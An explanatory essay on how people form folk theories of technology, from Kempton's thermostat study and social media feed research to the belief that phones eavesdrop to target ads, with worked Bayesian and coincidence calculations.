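# How users form folk theories of what AI systems can do and secretly intend

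## What a folk theory is

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people without inside knowledge use to make sense of how a system behaves and to decide how to act towards it. Suppose a woman tells a friend over lunch that she is thinking of buying a tent, and that evening an ad for tents appears on her phone. She cannot remember searching for one, so she concludes that the phone was listening. She has no way to read the phone's software or the advertising company's records, so she bases her explanation on what she could observe, which is that the ad appeared a few hours after the conversation. The explanation also leads her to expect ads related to her other conversations, and she may start leaving the phone in the next room when she wants to talk.

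People hold folk theories about the order of posts on social media, voice assistants and chatbots. Researchers are interested in these theories largely because people act on them, whether or not they are true.

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used "folk theory" for explanations that a social group shares and that its members pick up from everyday experience or from one another. He called them theories because they use abstractions that carry over to similar cases, yield predictions and guide behaviour. In cognitive science, Gelman and Legare (2011) emphasise causation in *Concepts and Folk Theories*, where a folk theory is an intuitive account of what causes what that people build to make sense of events and act on them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, then narrowed the idea to technology. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive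 Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, uses the term for informal theories that individuals develop to explain a technological system's effects and that guide their behaviour towards the system.

In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) compared four of these definitions for a conference panel. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on how causal and how intuitive the theories have to be. The definitions also differ on who the folk are. Kempton's requires a group, the one from human-computer interaction allows for an individual, and another of the panel's four covers only non-professionals. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe the manner of explaining and not the person, so researchers and policymakers can hold folk theories too. That seems the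 better choice for AI systems, because an engineer at one company usually has no inside knowledge of what another company's product does with its users' data.

### Neighbouring ideas

A mental model is a person's picture of a system's parts and how they work together, and it is more mechanical than a folk theory. The person should be able to use it to predict what the system would do if some input changed. It need not match how the system actually works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing anything about the thermodynamics of cooling. Folk theories are broader and include beliefs about what a system's builders want. "The microphone records speech, and software picks out the names of products" is part of a mental model. "The company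 will use anything it can get" describes almost no mechanism, but it may have more influence on how the woman with the tent ad behaves. Many examples could still count as either, and DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), call mental models "a close cousin" of folk theories.

Kempton contrasts folk theories with "institutionalized" ones, which specialists learn from the literature or from controlled experiments. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes how incomplete folk theories can be. People who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components, and they often don't notice the gap until they try. Keil calls such intuitive theories "a mess". But individual scientists' theories also have gaps and inconsistencies. For example, most researchers who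 use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become a picture. Keil argues that science succeeds because scientists divide the labour and know whom to trust for knowledge they lack.

Laypeople defer to experts too, and for locks and toilets this works well. It works less well for a proprietary system, because the people who understand it best work for the company whose motives are in doubt. The woman with the tent ad could ask the phone's maker whether it listens, but if she thinks the maker is spying on her, its denial will do little to change her mind.

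A rumour has to circulate, whereas someone can form a folk theory alone and never mention it. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines a rumour as an unverified statement, relevant to what people need to know, that circulates in conditions of ambiguity or threat and helps them make sense of a situation and manage risk. A rumour can also be a bare report ("the factory is closing") with no explanation. As *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) points out, a rumour may be true or false, and rumours can be especially valuable when official sources have reasons to hide information.

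A conspiracy theory makes a stronger claim. Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories*, propose that it asserts that pervasive lying to the public allows some group to pursue a harmful and self-serving agenda. They too leave open whether the assertion is true. By this standard, "my phone listened to me" is not yet a conspiracy theory, because a person might believe it and also believe that the company discloses the listening in its terms of service. It becomes one when the believer adds that the companies listen for profit, harm everyone by doing so, and lie about it.

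### Two theories of a thermostat

Kempton chose home heating because nobody has to study thermostats at school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day and so must be relying on some idea of how it works. He inferred two theories from interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy in general and 8 longer interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and thermostats.

In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and keeps it steady by switching the furnace on and off. The furnace runs at a single rate. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal: the further you push it, the more power the system puts out.

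The two theories lead to different predictions when someone comes home to a cold house, wants it at 68°F, and turns the dial to 85. Under the valve theory, the higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, so the house reaches 68 sooner and someone then has to turn the dial back down. Under the feedback theory, the furnace produces heat at the same rate as it would with the dial at 68, so the house reaches 68 no sooner, and the only effect of the higher setting is that the furnace keeps running past that temperature. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

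Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents asked said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. In a survey of 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted. Kempton also had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one of them, someone changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anyone was likely to be awake. A person who thought of the dial as a valve would do this to try to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. But Kempton could not interview these households, and he conceded that a couple who disagreed about the temperature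 might leave the same record.

More surprisingly, the study defends the valve theory, although it is wrong. A person who comes in from the cold does not feel warm when the air first reaches 68°F, because their clothes and the walls are still cold, so a spell at a higher setting is more comfortable. In very cold weather, draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms of many houses, and turning the dial up is the right response. The valve theory also correctly implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls and roof. One informant's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, wrongly believed that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever fuel the lower setting had saved overnight.

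Some of this gives the valve theory too much credit. People who hold the feedback theory can also turn the dial up for a while if they still feel cold, and people who hold the valve theory could just as easily make the husband's mistake about the morning. Kempton also lists drawbacks of the valve theory, chiefly a great deal of needless adjustment and the fuel wasted whenever someone forgets to turn the dial back down. A more modest claim still holds: a false theory can lead people to the right action often enough that they never have reason to give it up.

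### Useful and true

Social media researchers have mostly taken the same view. DeVito and colleagues consider a folk theory "good enough" for a user if it helps them reach their goals, whether or not anyone could prove it correct. This is a sensible way to study why people hold the theories they do, but it makes a theory's worth depend on the goal. Bill's theory, for example, kept him comfortable but would not have helped to repair the thermostat.

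Usefulness also depends on the system staying the same, as a thermostat does from one winter to the next. DeVito imagines a closeted queer woman who uses Facebook both for support from the local queer community and to keep in touch with an intolerant family. She reasons that Facebook works out what a post is about and shows it to people with matching interests, so she fills her queer posts with tags and keywords that should keep them away from her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook makes a change she can't see. A theory that is merely useful doesn't help her predict this, and she may learn of the change from her family.

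The difference between a useful theory and a true one matters in practice for the woman with the tent ad. Suppose she switches off the microphone for every app on her phone. That protects her if the phone was listening, but if the ad came from somewhere else, whatever produced it is still running and she feels safer than she is.

### Weighing an observation

The valve theory lasts partly because so little of what happens in a heated house counts against it. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Take two rival hypotheses, H and R, and an observation E, and write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

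P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

The left-hand side is the odds of H against R after the observation, and P(H) / P(R) is the odds before it. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observation is if H is true than if R is true.

Suppose a man thinks there is a one in ten chance that his thermostat is a feedback switch rather than a valve, which is odds of 1 to 9. He turns the dial up and the house gets warmer. This is practically certain under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, however many times he repeats it. One night he hears the furnace start and stop several times, apparently with nobody near the dial. Say that the probability of this is 0.9 if the thermostat is a feedback switch and 0.05 if it is a valve, since someone might have adjusted the dial without his knowing. The likelihood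 ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the probability that the thermostat is a feedback switch is now two thirds.

Bill had heard his parents' furnace do this. He told Kempton that theirs must be a more sophisticated device, and kept thinking of his own thermostats as valves. This explanation was not irrational in itself, because evidence about one furnace applies to another only as far as the two are alike. But it let him keep his theory easily. Seven months later he said he had forgotten the feedback idea and had probably gone back to his old habits.

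In the tent ad example, it is easy to overlook the ratio's denominator, the probability that the ad would have appeared even if no microphone was involved. Estimating it requires some idea of how advertisers find their audience.

### How the systems work

Advertisers pay companies such as Google and Meta to show ads to people who are likely to want their products. The companies infer who those people are from the records of searches, purchases, locations and contacts that people leave as they use their devices. Many shops' websites and apps contain code that reports each visit to an advertising company, so looking at a tent in an online shop can lead to tent ads in an unrelated app. Advertisers can also upload a list of their customers and ask the company to find similar people. When someone opens a page or an app, an automated auction chooses the ad in a fraction of a second, typically based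 on each advertiser's bid and an estimate of how likely this person is to respond. An ad can therefore reach someone who never searched for the product, because she resembles people who did, or because it is May and the shop is advertising to everyone in her city.

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when they open the app. The simplest kind puts the newest post first. A ranked feed scores each available post for each user and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Popowski and colleagues explain that on most large platforms, the score combines measures of engagement, such as likes, shares, comments, views and time spent looking at a post, usually with some preference for newer posts. Two people who follow the same accounts can therefore see different posts, and a user can miss a friend's news even though nobody decided to hide it. Platforms tend not to publish the exact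 formula, so users have to guess how it works from the posts they see.

A chatbot is a product built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The product picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Lin distinguishes several things that shape the answer. In training, the model's developer adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, first on a very large body of text and then on example answers and people's ratings of answers. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the product. The chatbot's operator, the company that runs it, adds written instructions, called a system prompt, which users do not usually see. The model's input also includes the conversation so far, up to a length limit. Many products also keep notes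 or a profile of the user outside the model and insert parts of them into later conversations.

Lin traces two common and opposite errors to a confusion between these layers. Some people think a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers them all, while others think it remembers nothing. In a product with stored memory, the weights do not change as the user types, but a detail from a chat in March can turn up in an answer in June. A user who has forgotten the March chat sees no obvious way the chatbot could have got that detail.

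## How people work out what a social media feed is doing

DeVito and colleagues interviewed a student who had recently moved from India to the United States and posted photos on Instagram to show friends in India what American life was like. At first the photos got little attention. Then, while searching Instagram for information about a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, the searchable labels that people add to posts. The student decided that hashtags were the main factor in who sees a post, and started using them. The photos got more attention, including from the people they were meant for, and the student still held the theory when interviewed.

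People tend to form folk theories of a feed when something turns out differently from what they expected. They generally look for information, settle on a provisional explanation and act on it, then keep or revise it depending on what happens. DeVito and colleagues draw the process as a loop, because acting on a theory gives people new things to observe.

But the student's test was weak. Hashtags also let people find photos by searching, so the extra attention may not have come from how Instagram ranks its feed. The student may also have taken better photos or gained followers in the meantime. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, the hashtag theory may have lasted only because acting on it worked.

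### Posts that never appear

A ranked feed leaves posts out without showing a gap, so many people don't notice that any are missing. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) recruited 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The researchers asked them to imagine that a friend had shared a public post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would. They did not know that Facebook left anything out, and if they missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

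Most of the 15 who knew about the filtering had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more than others. One of them had more than 900 friends and felt that only about 30 ever appeared. Seven reasoned that there was too much on Facebook for anyone to see it all. Only three had heard about the filtering from other people or the news.

The users who were aware of the algorithm opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest, and all of them had adjusted their feed settings. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group were aware too, and Facebook shows such people how many users each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to awareness. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm without outside help. This is plausible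 for the page managers, who could see the figures for their posts. But the users who adjusted their settings could easily have done so because they already knew about the filter.

The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, a tool they had built for the study. One view listed everything the person's friends had posted over a period of up to a week on the left and the posts Facebook had put in the feed on the right. Another sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the feed. Eleven of the previously unaware users discovered that they had been wrong about people they knew. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. One thought a friend had deactivated her account because of family trouble, and the participant quoted in the paper's title had taken a friend's silence to mean that they weren't close.

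These users had already attributed the silence to their friends, and that explanation fit well enough that they had no reason to suspect a filter.

Many participants were angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering during the session, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday messages between other people. When allowed to correct Facebook's choices, participants moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown", but only 17% of individual posts.

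Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some had become choosier about what they liked, and others visited a friend's page so that the friend would show up in their feed again. One had stopped using Facebook altogether. The study had no control group, though, and people whose habits had changed may have been more likely to reply.

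### Ten theories of one feed

While exploring FeedVis, participants also tried to explain how Facebook chose the posts. The 2015 paper left these explanations for later work, and Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) reported ten folk theories in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*. That paper also describes interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw their unfiltered feeds. The participants in the two papers are probably the same people, so it is safer to count them as one sample.

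Outsiders could only roughly compare the theories with the real feed. Facebook had disclosed that the feed depended on people's connections and activity. A press report cited in the 2015 paper put the number of factors at close to 100,000. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* gives a quotation for each theory. Two of the theories fit well with ranking by engagement. Under the "personal engagement theory", the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Under the "global popularity theory", posts with many likes and comments reach more people.

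The "control panel theory" is that the feed follows the user's settings. One participant had hidden posts such as daily horoscopes and thought this might be why they no longer appeared. Facebook did offer such settings, so the theory is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what happens to the feed of someone who never changes them. The "format theory" is that plain-text posts reach more people than posts with photos or videos. Such an effect could easily exist among 100,000 factors, but nobody could confirm it without Facebook's data or a controlled experiment.

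Other participants had nearly given up on finding a mechanism. The "randomness theory" was that Facebook might pick a fifth of a friend's posts by chance. This describes a ranking system poorly, but someone who can observe only a few of the factors will have trouble telling the effect of the others from chance. In the "Eye of Providence theory", Facebook was powerful, perceptive and ultimately unknowable. One man who held it saw very liberal posts from his friends and inferred that Facebook had detected his politics. If most of his friends were liberal, he would probably have seen such posts anyway, so they were little evidence that Facebook had detected his views.

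Most of the ten theories could be true at once, because so many factors are involved. But to predict whether a particular post will appear, a user also needs to know how much each factor counts, which is very hard to learn by looking at a feed.

The FeedVis interface has seams, which are deliberate visible hints about how a hidden process works. People who used it formed theories quickly, including those who had started the session unaware that there was anything to explain. But FeedVis showed what Facebook had left out without showing why, so people had plenty of material for theories and little evidence to settle which was right. In the last phase, the researchers gave participants tasks, such as getting a cousin's post to appear, and asked how they would do them. Participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight of the 40 could not think of a plan. That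 is understandable, because most of the other theories concern things a user cannot change, such as how popular a friend's post is.

### Where the information comes from

DeVito and colleagues studied the same problem from the perspective of people who post and want to know who will see their posts. Their 28 participants were aged 19 to 25 and came from in and around a large Midwestern university. Each discussed whichever of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter they posted to most. The interviewer wrote each factor the participant mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the factors determine who sees a post. Most people made a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The interviewer then added cards for factors from earlier research, such as location or time of posting, and asked the participant to revise the arrangement.

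About 89% of participants used information from inside the platform, mostly by watching their feeds. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the location card because Instagram did not seem to favour posts from friends in the United States over those from friends at home. This is better reasoning than the hashtag student's because the exchange student checked the theory against a prediction that could fail, and found that it did. Another participant noticed a button for hiding similar content and inferred that content affects the ranking.

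Half of the participants also used outside sources, such as friends and magazine articles. One had long suspected, from watching Facebook, that likes and comments affected what people saw. She treated her boyfriend's agreement as confirmation, but he had got the idea from a Reddit post, so his agreement supports her suspicion only if whoever wrote the post knew more than she did.

People also filled gaps in their understanding by guessing at the platform's motives. One participant believed that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts at the top of the feed because it made money from them.

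Everyone who relied only on inside information scored above the sample's average on a measure of web skills, and everyone who relied only on outside information scored below it. DeVito and colleagues suggest that less skilled users have trouble reading a platform's cues and so depend on friends for help. They may be right, but judging by the percentages, only about three people relied solely on outside sources.

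The researchers judged 60.7% of the theories to be malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant used three times as many factors after seeing the extra cards. Another stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer questioned it. One person with a rigid theory rejected every new card and said they trusted their own observations. People with rigid theories tended to have built them from what they saw on the platform, with little input from anyone else. It is hard to know how flexible users' theories would be outside the laboratory, where nobody gives them a list of factors they may have missed.

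### When the platform changes

The closeted woman's theory in DeVito's example worked until Facebook made a change she couldn't see. To find out how real users cope with such changes, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. She chose them because misjudging who will see a post can seriously harm them. In weekly exercises, they drew how a platform gets their posts to other people and listed the changes they had noticed over the previous four years.

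All 25 participants knew that some automated process was at work, but their theories varied in how detailed they were. DeVito sorts them into four levels. People at the simplest level, "basic awareness", know that something happens between posting and being seen, which one participant labelled "internet magic". People at the level of "causal powers" can name an effect, such as the platform selecting which posts friends see. Those with "mechanistic fragments" can list factors that might drive the selection, and those with "mechanistic ordering" arrange the factors into something like a program. One participant drew a rule that sent a post to the top of the feed if it was gathering likes quickly, and to a niche audience if it wasn't.

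Every participant noticed changes to visible features, such as Twitter allowing longer posts. All but three also noticed changes to what an algorithm was doing, though they usually described these changes without mentioning an algorithm. The clues were often ambiguous. One participant, who was getting far fewer reactions than five years earlier, wondered whether the algorithm had changed or friends were using Facebook less. A drop in reactions also leads some users to suspect shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly limits who sees their posts.

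Participants regarded keeping up with changes as work, and whether they did it depended largely on what DeVito calls "platform spirit", a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. If a change seemed to violate that sense, they might limit their use of the platform or leave instead of adapting, so people can stop using a folk theory without having found it wrong.

DeVito counted anything a participant perceived as a change, whether or not the platform had actually changed. This suits a study of how people respond, but it cannot be used to measure how often they were responding to a real change.

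### Testing a theory on a live feed

More recent work suggests that users get stuck when they try to test their theories. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen et al., 2026) reports on seven design workshops with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants had many cause-and-effect explanations for their feeds, but they could not clearly connect what they did with how the feed changed and how they felt afterwards. The researchers call this disconnect "entanglement". It arises partly because users don't know how to tell the system what they want, and partly because they can't tell what effect their actions had. For example, someone who watches an upsetting video to the end may send the feed the same signal as someone who enjoyed it.

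Researchers with many accounts can run tests that a single user can't. Some TikTok users say that the app's "Not Interested" button fails to stop unwanted videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using an audit, which examines a system from outside by controlling what goes in and recording what comes out. They ran the app on simulated phones and copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, if one then skipped cooking videos while another marked them "Not Interested", the researchers could attribute a large difference between the two feeds to that choice.

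In a trial with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the videos in the feeds of accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that used the button to signal disinterest. The last figure was not significantly different from that of a feed with no personalisation. The researchers then ran fifteen larger experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the unwanted topic more than skipping did in ten experiments, and there was no clear difference in the other five. In a last phase, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and watched the topic again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 experiments after skipping, and less often after use of the button.

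The users' theory is therefore wrong if it means that the button does nothing. But they could easily have formed it from experience, because someone who presses the button and later watches a few such videos may well see more of them. The audit does not establish how little watching is enough, because its test accounts watched every video on the topic that they came across. A user also has only one account, so they see what happened after they pressed the button but have to guess what would have happened if they hadn't. This leaves them without one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

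### How far to trust the interviews

The best-known figure in this research, that 62.5% of participants were unaware of the algorithm, comes from a study of 40 people around one university town more than a decade ago. They were not a random sample of Facebook users, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. By 2019, everyone in DeVito's study knew that an algorithm was involved. She recruited participants differently, so the two studies don't show a trend, but the older figure is a poor guide to what people know now.

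The later samples are even smaller, and their participants are mostly young. Milton and colleagues' participants had a mean age of 25.5, and DeVito and colleagues' averaged under 21. In a larger study, *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then used two further samples of about 1,500 each to find which metaphors tend to go together. This gives a better idea of which attitudes are common, but a metaphor shows little about how a person arrived at it.

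Interviewers also help to produce the theories they record. Someone who has never wondered how a feed works will usually come up with an answer when a researcher asks, and may not think about it again. To limit this, DeVito and colleagues told participants that there were no wrong answers, and had each person arrange their own factors before giving them any others. The first arrangement is therefore better evidence of what people already believed than the second. It is less certain that people move from surprise to explanation to test. That sequence is a reasonable reconstruction, but few researchers have watched it happen. Participants mostly recalled how they had come to their theories, sometimes years later, and people tend to remember such things as tidier than they were.

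Most of these studies do not measure how accurate the theories are, partly because the platforms keep their formulas secret. Popowski and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own feeds. They made 25 ranking algorithms and showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no explanation. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher.

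People predicted the algorithm's rankings well when it ranked by a concept that came easily to mind, that held together as one idea, and that they and the algorithm applied in the same way. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to chance. The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People could predict a large language model that ranked by a familiar concept, but not an algorithm that simply counted words they would never have thought to look for.

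Participants in this experiment could not like a post and see how the feed changed, as they could on a real platform, so it tests only what people can learn by looking. It still helps make sense of the ten Facebook theories. "Engagement" is a familiar and fairly coherent idea, but Popowski and colleagues point out that users cannot weight its parts the way a platform does. Someone could be right to hold the personal engagement theory and still fail to predict whether their cousin's post will appear tomorrow.

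## From an uncanny prediction to a hidden mechanism

The woman who saw a tent ad after talking about tents over lunch would not say that she was guessing. She has reasons, which go roughly like this:

1. I talked about buying a tent, and my phone was on the table.
2. A few hours later, the phone showed me an ad for tents.
3. Nothing else could have revealed that I was interested in tents.
4. The ad is too unlikely to have come up by chance.
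5. So the phone recorded the conversation, and a company used the recording to choose the ad.

Researchers call what she saw a conversation-related ad, meaning one that seems to match something the person recently said aloud. Her conclusion is the eavesdropping belief, the belief that a device records offline conversations to target ads. She reaches it by elimination, so its strength depends on her reasons for ruling out other explanations. Finding out whether phones really do this takes technical tests, but most people have only the ad to go on.

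### What she didn't notice

She did talk about a tent and see the ad, but she noticed the ad largely because of the conversation. Psychologists call this priming: meeting an idea once changes how a person responds to it the next time. Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, think that people would probably have received such ads even without the conversation. If a tent ad had appeared in a week when nobody mentioned camping, she would have scrolled past it. She also doesn't keep track of the things she talked about that never turned into ads, such as the car's brakes or a neighbour's new kitchen, so she remembers the one match without knowing how many misses there were.

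She may also have the order of events wrong, and the ad may have led to the conversation. Suppose she scrolled past a tent ad at breakfast without taking it in, and it put camping in her mind by lunchtime. Advertisers often show a person the same ad more than once, so she could easily see it again in the evening, when she was ready to notice it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because people don't remember the first ad.

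### Other ways to find out about the tent

The claim that nothing else could have revealed her interest depends on her memory. Segijn and colleagues point out that people forget what they have looked up, but computers store it. She might have opened a page about campsites in March and forgotten it. She can check her search history, but it won't include the time she spent looking at a friend's holiday photos.

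Other people also leave the digital traces that advertising companies use. Her friend may have looked up tents on the way home from lunch, or her husband may have done so the night before. *The Silent Eavesdropper*, a University of Minnesota article about Segijn's research, mentions that someone nearby may have made a similar search. A few of the Americans in Segijn and colleagues' survey suggested something similar, that ads follow the interests of people whose phones have been close to theirs. If the friend's search produced the ad, the woman is right that the conversation led to it but wrong about how. So even if ads did tend to follow conversations, that would not prove that phones record them.

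The conversation and the ad may also have a common cause. In May, the weather makes people talk about camping and makes shops advertise tents. No company needs to learn anything about her for this to happen, but it isn't pure chance either, so her list of reasons misses it. People who work in advertising take this possibility seriously. Advertising Research Foundation's *Are Devices Really Listening?* (2026), a summary of a survey of them, reports that many attribute conversation-related ads to trending topics, earlier online activity, predictive analytics, or confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits a belief one already has. Most thought it technically possible to target ads from conversations, but they disagreed on whether anyone in the industry does it.

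### How much a system can infer

People would find these alternatives easier to accept if they knew how much a computer can work out from ordinary data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this for language models with a short post whose writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a milky tea. The writer also remembers watching the opening ceremony of the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details point to Doha, where Industrial Area is a well-known district, and to someone aged about 28 to 33, though the post states neither a city nor an age. The city seems a better inference than the age, since a six-year-old in 2010 would now be only 22.

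The same approach works for other attributes. *Beyond PII* (2025) lists location, age, income and sex among the things that language models can infer from text, and notes that researchers were predicting such attributes with older methods long before. The instructions for one such test, included in *GraphProfiler* (2026), let the model use concrete clues such as the ages of someone's children or the timing of their education, but tell it not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), even basic classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, often predicted the personality type, country or gender of Reddit commenters better than a naive guess would, although the results varied by attribute and topic.

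These papers show that people reveal a good deal without meaning to, so never having told anyone something is a weak reason to think that a company could not know it. But predictions that beat a naive guess can still be wrong much of the time, and none of the papers shows what an advertising company does with its own data.

But knowing that a woman is in her thirties, has two children and lives near a national park only makes it sensible to advertise tents to her. It doesn't explain why the ad appeared on the day she talked about a tent. Chance can explain such timing more often than most people expect.

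### Two hundred ads a day

Suppose, for illustration, that she sees 200 ads a day and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching something she said that day. She should then expect 200 / 5,000 = 0.04 matches a day, or about one every 25 days. Ten million people like her would see 400,000 matches a day even if nobody were listening to them.

It doesn't feel like this to her, because she is thinking about tents. If she mentions 20 products a day, any particular one has only about a 1 in 500 chance of turning up in an ad that day. She is right to be surprised when one does, but she would have been equally surprised by an ad for any of the other 19, or by a match on any other day of the month.

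The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller explained coincidences along these lines in 1989. *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) summarises their account as saying that everyday life offers a vast number of opportunities for a coincidence, and that people are flexible about what counts as one. The woman would probably have been just as struck by an ad for sleeping bags, or by a tent ad the next morning. People also underestimate how fast the opportunities multiply. Most are surprised to learn that in a group of only 23 there is a 50% chance that two people share a birthday, but 23 people make 253 pairs, and any of those pairs could match.

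Diaconis and Mosteller called the general principle the "law of truly large numbers". Nautilus' *Coincidences in My Life Have Me Wondering* explains that with enough opportunities, even extremely unlikely events become probable. If each person has a one in a million chance of seeing a very exact match on a given day, about ten of our ten million people will see one today, and they are the people most likely to post about it.

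The figure of 1 in 5,000 is invented, and real ads are not random. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social media advertising loads as prices* that choosing ads for individual users improves the match between users and ads. People also tend to talk about what interests them. Both should make matches more common than they would be with random ads.

### When a coincidence is evidence

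Coincidences can still deserve attention. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) begins with the cholera outbreak that killed more than 500 people in London in 1854. The physician John Snow, who already doubted that bad air spread the disease, found the victims tightly clustered around one water pump and correctly blamed the water. During the Second World War, many Londoners thought that German flying bombs were landing in clusters too. After the war, R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company divided part of south London into small squares and counted how many of 537 bombs had hit each one. The counts were consistent with bombs falling at random.

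On Griffiths and Tenenbaum's definition, a coincidence is an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory a person currently favours, but not necessarily by enough to make them accept it, because the alternative was improbable to start with. Their 2001 paper measures how big a coincidence is by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

coincidence(x) = log [ P(x | regular) / P(x | random) ]

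Here x is what happened, "regular" means that a process with some pattern produced x, and "random" means that chance produced it. Four strangers all born on October 4 are no less likely by chance than four born on May 14, July 8, August 21 and December 25. The first set is a much bigger coincidence because some patterns would make it likely, while it is hard to think of one that would produce the second.

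The same calculation works for the tent ad, again with invented numbers. Suppose a company that was listening would show her an ad for one in ten of the products she mentions. The probability of the tent ad is then about 1 in 10 if the phone is listening and 1 in 500 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 50. If she previously put the chance that her phone listens at 1 in 100, she should now put it at about a third. If she started at 1 in 10, she should now be about 85% sure.

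Her conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how likely she thought listening was at the start, and 1 in 10 is a defensible estimate. Her phone has a microphone, and companies make money by knowing what she wants. Segijn and colleagues accept that such listening is technically possible, though companies deny doing it.

But her estimate leaves out the misses. In 25 days she mentions 500 products. If the company acted on one in ten, she would have seen about 50 matching ads, but she has seen only one. This is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis she has just become 85% sure of.

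She could reply that the company acts on only a few of the things it hears, say one in 500. Then she should expect about two matches in 25 days, one from the listening and one by chance, instead of one. If matches occur independently, the probability of seeing exactly one is about 0.27 with the listening and 0.37 without it, so the single tent ad is very slightly better evidence that nobody is listening. Her real figures would be different, and she won't notice every match. But a company that rarely used what it heard would be nearly impossible to detect by waiting for a striking ad.

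Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2007 experiments suggest that people judge the strength of coincidences quite accurately, and go wrong by overestimating how plausible the new cause was to begin with. Coincidences with ads are probably harder to judge than coincidences with birthdays, because anyone can see roughly how chance spreads birthdays over a year, but only the advertising companies have good figures for how often tent ads appear anyway.

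### Ads that fit nothing else

Believers have a good reply to much of this, because some ads don't fit their usual profile. *Does Your Phone Eavesdrop?*, a post on the blog of the law firm Pfeiffer Law, describes a phone call in which a friend of the writer mentioned going to a "Tater Tot Happy Hour" at Sonic, a fast-food chain. The writer never eats fast food, and there was no Sonic in the area. About an hour later, Instagram showed the writer an ad for Sonic's cheap tater tots.

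A forgotten search and a clever inference from the writer's habits are both unlikely explanations here. Respondents in Segijn and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for believing in eavesdropping. They said the product was too niche, or that they had never searched for it or even thought about it before. These are the right things to look for, because a rarer ad is less likely to match a conversation by chance.

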